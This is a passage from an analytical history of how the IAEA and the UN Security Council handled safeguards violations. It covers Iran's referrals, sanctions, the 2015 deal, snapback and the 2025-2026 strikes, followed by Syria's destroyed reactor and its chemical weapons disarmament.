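The Board adopted the resolution on 4 February by 27 votes to 3. According to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006), Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained. The resolution asked ElBaradei to send the Council all the IAEA's reports and resolutions on the case and to tell it what steps the Board required of Iran. Findlay calls this "rather tortuous", but thinks it had the advantage of leaving the initiative with the Board, which understood the technical questions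 better.

Inspectors immediately lost some of their access. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which its parliament had never ratified, and had the IAEA remove any seals and cameras that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. On 11 February it began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge, according to the Arms Control Association.

### What the Council imposed, and what it did not

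The Council began with a presidential statement in March 2006. Over the next four years it adopted six resolutions.

| Resolution | Date and vote (for–against–abstaining) | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006, 14–1–0 | A binding demand that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006, 15–0–0 | The first sanctions: a ban on supplying goods for sensitive nuclear and missile work, and a freeze on the assets of named people and organisations |
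| 1747 | 24 March 2007, 15–0–0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports, and more asset freezes, including one on the state-owned Bank Sepah |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008, 14–0–1 | Travel bans, tighter controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and a call to inspect suspect cargo |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008, 15–0–0 | No new sanctions; a repeat of the earlier demands |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010, 12–2–1 | A ban on selling Iran tanks, warplanes and other heavy weapons, a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, and a panel of experts |

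Brazil and Turkey voted against the last of these. A few weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to agree to send some of its enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel, and they thought new sanctions would wreck the arrangement.

Iran never obeyed the demand to suspend enrichment, which it considered a violation of its rights under the NPT. Findlay therefore thought it pointless for the IAEA to keep reporting on whether Iran had complied. The reports did at least let every government follow the programme's growth. Iran was enriching uranium with 164 centrifuges in April 2006 and with nearly 3,000 by the end of 2007. In February 2010 it began enriching to almost 20 per cent, which takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA (2010) reported that Iran had produced about 33 kilograms of uranium gas at that level by November.

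None of the UN resolutions stopped Iran from selling oil. The US and the EU did most of the damage to Iran's economy with their own measures. In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed annex on signs that Iran had worked on nuclear weapon design, based on information it judged "overall, credible". Within weeks Congress passed a law threatening to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. Countries could win exemptions for their banks by buying much less Iranian oil. The EU agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil, and in March SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that banks use to send payment instructions, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU rules.

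China and Russia objected to these measures and would almost certainly have vetoed them in the Council. But they had voted for all the UN resolutions, which gave Western governments a legal demand to enforce. The preamble to Resolution 1929 had also noted a possible link between Iran's energy income and its nuclear programme. This wording did not ban oil purchases, but it helped the US and the EU present their sanctions as an extension of the Council's.

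### The 2015 deal

In November 2013 Iran and six governments (the Council's permanent members and Germany) reached an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and diluted or converted its 20 per cent stock in return for limited relief from sanctions. The seven governments completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015, after two extensions of the talks and a series of missed deadlines.

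Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. The deal cut that to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium during the first ten years. For fifteen years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. It would not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain that Western governments had exposed in 2009, and would rebuild the Arak reactor so that it made much less plutonium. The US government estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

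Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. The IAEA would also monitor its production of centrifuge parts for twenty years and its uranium mines and mills for twenty-five, which would make it harder to supply a secret plant. If Iran refused access to a suspect site, the dispute could last no more than 24 days. A commission of the parties would decide it by five votes out of eight, so the US and the Europeans could together outvote Iran, China and Russia.

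Sanctions relief would begin once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the main cuts. The Council would end its earlier sanctions, though temporary limits on arms and missiles would apply and a procedure called snapback could restore the sanctions. The EU would lift its oil and banking sanctions, and the US would stop penalising foreign companies for most business with Iran but keep its own trade embargo.

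Iran did not have to confess to weapons work. In December 2015 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported no sign of such work after 2009. He also said that Iran had not cooperated enough to settle some questions and that some of its explanations were implausible. The Board closed its consideration of the subject anyway, without declaring everything resolved. This left the inspectors with an incomplete history to check future declarations against, but if Iran had been required to confess fully, they might well have lost the access the deal gave them.

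### Why Iran agreed

Supporters of sanctions have strong evidence from Iran's economy. Crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. The economy shrank by roughly 7 per cent in 2012, and inflation passed 40 per cent the following year. Ahmadinejad's mismanagement contributed, but the timing suggests that the oil and banking sanctions were the main cause. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had campaigned on easing the country's isolation. His government reached an interim agreement within four months of his taking office.

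Sanctions look less effective when judged by the number of centrifuges Iran installed. That number grew more than a hundredfold between the first UN demand and the interim agreement, and it kept growing after the oil embargo began. Restrictions on imported materials probably slowed the work, since most of the machines were still the old, unreliable design that inspectors had recognised in 2003. Sabotage also slowed it. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the US and Israel, appears to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2009. But if sanctions delayed the programme, Iran still used the time to build it into something it could later trade for larger concessions.

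Others think the deal became possible because the US changed its position. The George W. Bush administration had insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely. In the spring of 2005 the Europeans turned down an Iranian plan that began with 3,000 centrifuges. In March 2013 American officials told Iranians at secret talks in Oman that they would consider a limited enrichment programme. This was three months before Rouhani's election, so the offer cannot have been a response to it. The final deal left Iran with more working centrifuges than it had proposed for the first stage of its 2005 plan.

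That comparison makes the earlier offer look better than it was, because Iran meant the 3,000 machines to be a step towards an industrial plant with tens of thousands. By 2015 it accepted a two-thirds cut in its machines, a small stockpile and much closer monitoring. Any deal probably required the United States to accept some enrichment, since Iran had refused to give it up under every level of pressure. The oil and banking sanctions better explain why Iran accepted such tight limits on the enrichment it kept. The UN sanctions had much less effect by themselves, and Iran had been under them for years without slowing its programme much.

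## Iran, 2018 to 2026: sanctions restored, a second referral and war

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the US out of the 2015 deal and restored US sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran observed the limits for one more year, then broke them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, including the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and cannot restore that knowledge, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

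Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants and measure the enriched uranium there, because the basic safeguards agreement gave them that right with or without the deal. They were also investigating four places that Iran had never declared, and that investigation led to the Board's second finding of non-compliance.

### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

Early in 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Later that year Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN that Iran had a secret nuclear store at a rug-cleaning plant. Inspectors went to the site, Turquzabad, in 2019 and detected particles of man-made uranium (Fortune, 2025). Iran at first kept inspectors out of two other sites, Varamin and Marivan, but let them take samples there in 2020, and they found more of these particles. They could not take samples at a fourth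 site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had demolished it after 2003.

Between 2020 and 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. In the last, it asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) went through the assessment site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Council, so they were not neutral, but their summary is detailed. Iran answered the assessment in a note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

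| Site | What the IAEA concluded | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 scientists used natural uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | The agency closed this matter in 2004, and the city had taken the land for a road |
| Marivan | In 2003 Iran ran explosive tests, four of them with full-scale versions of the explosives that compress a bomb's core | Workers at a disused mine were destroying old munitions |
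| Varamin | Iran ran a pilot plant for converting uranium from 1999 to 2003 | A company extracted sodium sulphate there until 2004 |
| Turquzabad | From 2009 to 2018 Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the earlier work there | It is a district of ordinary warehouses, and saboteurs probably left the uranium |

The IAEA concluded that the sites belonged to one undeclared programme, which lasted until the early 2000s. It also could not account for some of the roughly 10 kilograms of uranium metal that scientists had made at a Tehran laboratory. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so the missing metal could not have made a bomb. The agency was concerned because of what Iran had apparently used the metal for, and because Iran still would not say where the missing metal had gone.

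Iran objected that much of the evidence came from Israel, which had been assassinating Iranian scientists. That was a good reason for caution, but the inspectors had collected the uranium particles themselves. Sabotage could explain particles in a warehouse, but it does not explain a shortfall in a state laboratory's uranium accounts. Iran denies that there was a shortfall.

Iran also said the Board had closed the file on past weapons work in December 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this argument unconvincing, because the new investigation was about undeclared nuclear material. It adds that the findings do not indicate whether Iran intends to build weapons.

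### The finding of 12 June 2025

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), uses every legal route the Board has to the Security Council. It finds that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material "constitutes non-compliance" under Article XII.C of the Statute, and that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, under paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement. It also finds, under Article III.B.4, that the case raises questions for the Council. But the Board did not send a report, and said it would address the "timing and content" of one later. Solomon (2025), the American diplomat who spoke for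 the four sponsors (France, Germany, the UK and the US), told the Board that its vote created an opportunity for Iran to meet its obligations.

The Board made this finding in a resolution dated 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, and its June 2026 resolution only recalls it. The Arms Control Association wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. The date matters because Iran now says that the attacks caused what the Board calls violations. That may be true of the inspectors' present lack of access, but the Board made this finding before the attacks.

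### Did the finding help to start the war?

On the day of the vote, Iran told the IAEA that it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and install better centrifuges at Fordow. Inspectors were due to examine the new plant on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its scientists and military commanders. American aircraft joined the attack on the night of 21 June, and the strikes ended on 24 June.

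A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, answered that this came too late and that Israel had used the Board's resolution as its final pretext. The timing makes the charge look plausible. The Board had also given Israel a formal statement from an international body that Iran had broken its obligations, which Israel could not have produced by itself.

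But an attack on that scale takes months to prepare. Netanyahu said he ordered it in November 2024 and first planned it for April 2025. A 60-day deadline that Trump had set for nuclear talks also expired on 12 June. Israel may have chosen the day with the vote in mind, since the Board's calendar was public, but the vote is unlikely to have changed its decision. The finding was also a weak justification for a preventive war, because it mostly concerned work that had ended two decades earlier.

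Nearly the same sequence occurred in 2026. On 27 February the IAEA sent its members a confidential report that drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored near-weapons-grade uranium. The Cyprus Mail (2026) noted that day that Washington could use the report to support its case against Iran. The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Again, the report can hardly have caused the attack, since Trump had already massed forces in the region.

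Even so, Iran has twice seen an IAEA document come out the day before an attack, so it has less reason to help inspectors write the next one. Libya had the same worry in 2004.

### How the strikes ended access

Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. They stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all of them for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. This chronology comes from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report of 3 September that has the same title as the June resolution.

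The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known enrichment plants, which had held more than 20,000 centrifuges, but probably did not destroy all the enriched uranium. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any material it moved. Iran has not said what became of its enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium remains at one site (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

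In August 2025 Iran proposed new terms for inspections. Inspectors would request visits to undamaged plants case by case. For the bombed sites, Iran would send a report within a month of an agreement and then negotiate over access. The IAEA offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns, but insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures that required Iran to report on its uranium and damaged plants, but Iran never sent the report.

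The war therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left the IAEA unable to check what Iran did with the uranium it already had. Under its own standards, the IAEA should verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so in Iran for seventeen months.

### Why 440.9 kilograms means about ten bombs

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. News reports usually add that this is enough for ten bombs. That figure comes from the significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235:

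440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235

264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Put another way, one significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent (25 ÷ 0.60).

Iran would probably enrich the material further before using it, and would lose a little uranium-235 in the process. Suppose a plant turns the stock into uranium at 90 per cent and leaves waste at 10 per cent. If F is the amount going in and P is the amount of product, the uranium-235 has to balance:

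0.60F = 0.90P + 0.10(F − P), so P = 0.625F

The plant would then make about 276 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium containing 248 kilograms of uranium-235, or 9.9 significant quantities. "About ten" is a fair summary either way.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had roughly 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent. But Iran would still need a working enrichment plant, and would have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon around it. The estimate also covers the stock as it was before the bombing, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of it is still usable.

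### How snapback works

In 2015 Western governments would agree to lift the UN sanctions on Iran only if they could restore them later. Restoring them would ordinarily have required a new Security Council resolution, which China or Russia could veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal, avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

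1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council votes on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the draft.
4. If the Council has adopted no such resolution after 30 days, the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again.

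The Council did not have to find the complaint true. In effect, a Western permanent member that was party to the deal could both accuse Iran and decide the outcome. Iran accepted this, but the arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

The US tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the US had left the deal and so was no longer a participant, and the Council's president declined to act. France, Germany and the UK (the E3) were among the objectors. They still hoped to save the deal, and waited another five years before using snapback themselves.

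### The sanctions return

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. Iran responded mainly with the Cairo agreement, which the E3 did not think was enough.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which failed with the same vote totals. Each draft needed nine votes to pass, so both would have failed even if no country had a veto. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

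China, Russia and Iran say the sanctions were never restored. They argue that the E3 lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the economic benefits they had promised and by keeping sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. Russia made a similar argument against the US in 2020, citing an International Court of Justice opinion that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Iran adds that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its own commitments once the US withdrew. All three countries also say the E3 did not complete the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

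The E3 reply that they never left the deal and that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant. They started the dispute procedure in January 2020. By June 2025 Iran held 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times what the deal allowed.

The E3 have the better case on the text of the resolution, because it does not require the complaining government to have kept its own promises, and the objection that defeated the US in 2020 does not apply to countries that stayed in the agreement. Iran's complaint is stronger on fairness, since it kept to the agreement for a year after the US had broken it. But no court is going to rule on the dispute, so the Council would have to interpret its own resolution, and its members disagree.

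China and Russia also disagree with the E3 about what happened on 18 October 2025 (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). China and Russia say that Resolution 2231 expired in full on that date and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. The E3 say that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions are no longer in force.

On 20 November the IAEA's Board sided with the E3. It voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its uranium "without delay" and to ask Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions as well. Iran withdrew from the Cairo agreement the same day.

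### The blocked sanctions committee

The restored resolutions provided for a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions and for a panel of experts. The committee, known as the 1737 committee after the resolution that created it, works by consensus, so China and Russia can block any action.

The US held the Council's presidency in March 2026 and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia blocked the Council's programme for the month and objected to the draft report the US wanted to present. The US called the meeting for 12 March anyway, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it, and the agenda passed by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

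The vote let the Council discuss the sanctions but did not get the 1737 committee working. In April China and Russia opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the candidates for the panel of experts. The dispute also kept Council members from agreeing on chairs for their other committees, including the one on North Korea. China and Russia opposed another attempt to revive the 1737 committee, the day after the Board's September vote to report Iran, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

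Snapback stopped China and Russia from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but naming experts and adding companies to the sanctions list still required their agreement. The sanctions give Western governments a legal basis for their own measures, as the UN resolutions did before 2015. But China and Russia, Iran's two most powerful partners, do not recognise them, and the UN has no investigators to report on who is breaking them.

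### War and a second referral

The Council held these arguments during a war. The American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear facilities again. Iran attacked countries across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The US and Iran agreed on a ceasefire on 7 April, which Trump later extended indefinitely.

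The ceasefire did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. On 10 June 2026, hours after the US had launched airstrikes on Iran, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access. The IAEA resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), told Iran that it could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally and warned that the report to the Council might follow. Grossi later said that a US-Iran memorandum required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

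The Board voted on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Resolution GOV/2026/61 passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and China, Russia and Niger voting against. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board asked Grossi to send the Council his latest report and the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026. The Board also backed a diplomatic settlement.

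When the sponsors introduced the resolution, they told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance. Their statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), also lists five meetings at which the Board had deferred that obligation to give Iran more time. These delays are hard to reconcile with a strict duty. The sponsors had proposed the resolution that first postponed the report, so they too had treated its timing as a political choice.

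The delay did not lead Iran to cooperate, but it wasn't a fair test of whether waiting would work. The Board offered Iran more time on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next morning.

A report to the Council in 2006 led to the first UN sanctions within a year, but in 2026 the Western members believed that all the old sanctions were already back in force, and China and Russia could veto any new ones. The Council met on 27 October, although Russia rejected the legality of the meeting. In remarks quoted in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. He also said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

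The Council took up Iran again on 7 December, and the argument had not changed. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said the meeting had no legal basis because Resolution 2231 had expired, according to the state broadcaster's report *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (Press TV, 2026).

### Can a country under attack admit inspectors?

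Iran says it cannot return to normal safeguards. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told reporters in June 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had destroyed their "legal, technical, and operational foundations", Newsday reported. In September he called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". He told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

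This argument has considerable merit. The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors because they were not safe. Its General Conference had resolved years earlier that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. In November 2026 Iran was still citing Trump's public threats to bomb its nuclear sites again.

Iran also worries about what would happen to the information it gave inspectors. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran complained in a letter to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A declaration of the uranium's location would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. The IAEA cannot guarantee secrecy. In 2025 it found that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents.

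The four Western governments replied in November that Iran was "stonewalling". They said Grossi had made clear there was "no current technical reason" preventing access to the damaged sites, and that his inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In September Iran had let inspectors spend four days at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged. The safeguards agreement also requires Iran to report on its nuclear material, which it could do before inspectors visited any bombed site.

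Danger explains Iran's refusal of access well in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but less well at other times. In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also withholding access as leverage. Uncertainty about the uranium is one of the few things it still has to bargain with.

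The IAEA has suggested starting with "technical and gradual measures". In November it reported "increasing concern" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which inspectors had been due to visit on the morning Israel attacked. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

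## Syria: a destroyed reactor and chemical attacks

International inspectors built two cases against the government of Bashar al-Assad, and Russia protected it in the Security Council both times. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by secretly building a nuclear reactor. From 2016 investigators found that Syrian forces had attacked towns with chlorine and the nerve agent sarin, in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear case went no further than the Council. In the chemical case, governments got round Russia's veto by asking the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to assign blame itself. The OPCW inspects under the Convention, and no state has a veto there.

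### Identifying a building that was gone

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel and the US believed it was an unfinished reactor, but the US did not tell the IAEA until April 2008. Findlay writes that ElBaradei complained the delay had made his agency "look like fools". By June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building.

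Syria let inspectors visit the site once, that June. They could enter every building, but Syria would not show them the debris or any documents supporting its claim that the site had made missiles, so the IAEA had to rely on indirect evidence.

Photographs and satellite images from member states showed a structure of the right size and layout for a gas-cooled graphite reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon. The site also had river water for cooling, an electricity supply and little risk of earthquakes. One photograph suggested that Syria had tried to disguise the building's shape. But governments choose which images to share, and Israel refused to tell the IAEA why it had first suspected the site.

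The inspectors' own samples, which were harder to dismiss, contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, but uranium munitions use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA thought Syria's explanation unlikely.

Inspectors also asked about Syrian purchases of pumps, graphite and barium sulphate. Graphite slows the neutrons in this type of reactor, and barium sulphate helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the pumps were for water treatment, the graphite for steelmaking and the barium sulphate for radiotherapy clinics. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but it would be a considerable coincidence if all three were true.

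In May 2011 Amano, by then Director General, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Yousry Abushady, an experienced inspector who had not worked on the case, thought this was impossible. The safeguards department heard his objections but overruled him, and he says he resigned in protest.

The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria, although it had requested one in North Korea. ElBaradei saw "no obvious legal basis" for one. Findlay calls this reasoning odd, given how much evidence there was of undeclared work. Amano was more willing to press Syria, but a British adviser told him that he "cannot slay too many dragons at once", meaning that he already had Iran to deal with.

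IAEA staff disagreed even about how to handle a declared site. In February 2010 governors asked whether Syria had broken its agreement by refusing an inspection at a small research reactor in Damascus, where samples had also shown unexplained uranium. The agency's legal adviser avoided the word "violation" and said talks about a new date were under way. Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, complained privately that Syria's refusal had been "a golden ticket" and that the agency had wasted it.

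### A finding that the Council ignored

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and decided to report it to the Security Council. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), rests on Syria's failure to declare the reactor and provide its design. Unlike Iran when it built Natanz, Syria was bound by a rule requiring early notice of new plants, so the Board did not have to show that Syria had diverted nuclear material or wanted a bomb.

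Only 17 of the 35 members voted in favour. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against, 11 members abstained and Mongolia was absent. The abstainers included Brazil, India and South Africa, according to Seed Daily's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations*. Findlay calls it the most divisive vote on non-compliance in the IAEA's history. Russia told the Board that the site no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace.

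The UN Secretary-General passed the finding to the Council a week later. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment had already predicted that the Council would not act, because Russia and China had voted against the resolution. The Council took no action. By then Assad's forces were killing protesters, and Findlay thinks the civil war that followed left the Council with more urgent problems.

### What the new government showed inspectors

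Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. That September, the agency reported that samples from three places connected to the destroyed building also contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

The main discovery came in 2026, when Syria told the IAEA in a letter of 17 July that it had found nuclear material at another site. Grossi visited in August and said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal lay behind the walls, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The reactor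 at Yongbyon holds roughly 50 tonnes, so Syria apparently had enough fuel to start its own reactor. Grossi's team also saw a large store of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

Accounts differ on how certain the IAEA was in its September report. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* says the report kept the phrase "very likely". But Murphy writes that the report listed the reactor among the facilities that Syria should have declared, along with a plant that made the fuel and the site where it was stored. Either way, the 2011 assessment was right, although inspectors had made it after a single visit to a cleared site.

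Russia's argument to the Board turned out to be badly wrong. The building was gone, but a full load of reactor fuel remained, and no inspector monitored it during thirteen years of civil war. The fuel posed little immediate danger without the reactor. Still, the Board had asked in 2011 for access to "all information, sites, material and persons", and the Council never backed that demand.

On 9 September 2026, the day it voted to report Iran, the Board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Delegates applauded, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iraq never received a resolution like this. The uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA seals and cameras. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (European Union, 2026) welcomed the outcome but pressed Syria to accept an Additional Protocol, which it still had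 not done.

### How Syria came to give up its declared chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, and other estimates were lower. A UN team already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets.

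President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a red line, and now he prepared to bomb Syria. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. American and Russian negotiators agreed on a plan in Geneva five days later, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

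Assad told Russian television that he was acting because Russia had asked him to and that American threats had played no part. This is hard to believe, since Syria had refused to join the Convention for two decades and agreed to join within weeks of the threat. But the threat alone might have led only to air strikes, which could not safely have destroyed stores of nerve agent. Russia offered Assad a way to avoid the strikes and stay in power, and it had enough influence in Damascus to make him accept.

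The Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118, which it adopted unanimously on 27 September 2013. The resolution obliged Syria to cooperate with the OPCW and let inspectors go to any site they chose. The Council also decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. Despite this wording, the Council would need a new resolution to impose any measures, and Russia could veto it. Two years later, the Iran deal avoided this weakness with snapback.

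Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept most of its sarin as two ingredients to be mixed shortly before use: a compound called DF and the ordinary alcohol isopropanol. Syria itself destroyed around 120 tonnes of isopropanol. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the rest of the chemicals out of the port of Latakia between January and June 2014. Crews on an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised 581 tonnes of DF and about 20 tonnes of mustard agent at sea. Commercial plants in several countries had destroyed the remainder by January 2016.

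No state had given up a chemical arsenal during a civil war before. The operation removed most of what Assad could have used, but it could remove only what Syria had declared.

### Gaps in the declaration

In April 2014 the OPCW formed a team to check Syria's declaration. The team interviewed officials, read what records Syria would provide and took samples. At a military research site that Syria had not declared, inspectors found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent. Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into ordinary ones and dropped them, but it could not prove this.

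Syria answered the team's questions by changing its declaration at least 17 times. As in Iraq in the 1990s, each correction cast doubt on the rest of the declaration. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled seven. The OPCW said the other 19 might involve large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

The Convention offers a much stronger tool for such cases, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that the OPCW inspect any place in another member's territory, with as little as twelve hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. The accused state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.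 It may cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to certain rooms, but then it must find another way to show that it is complying.

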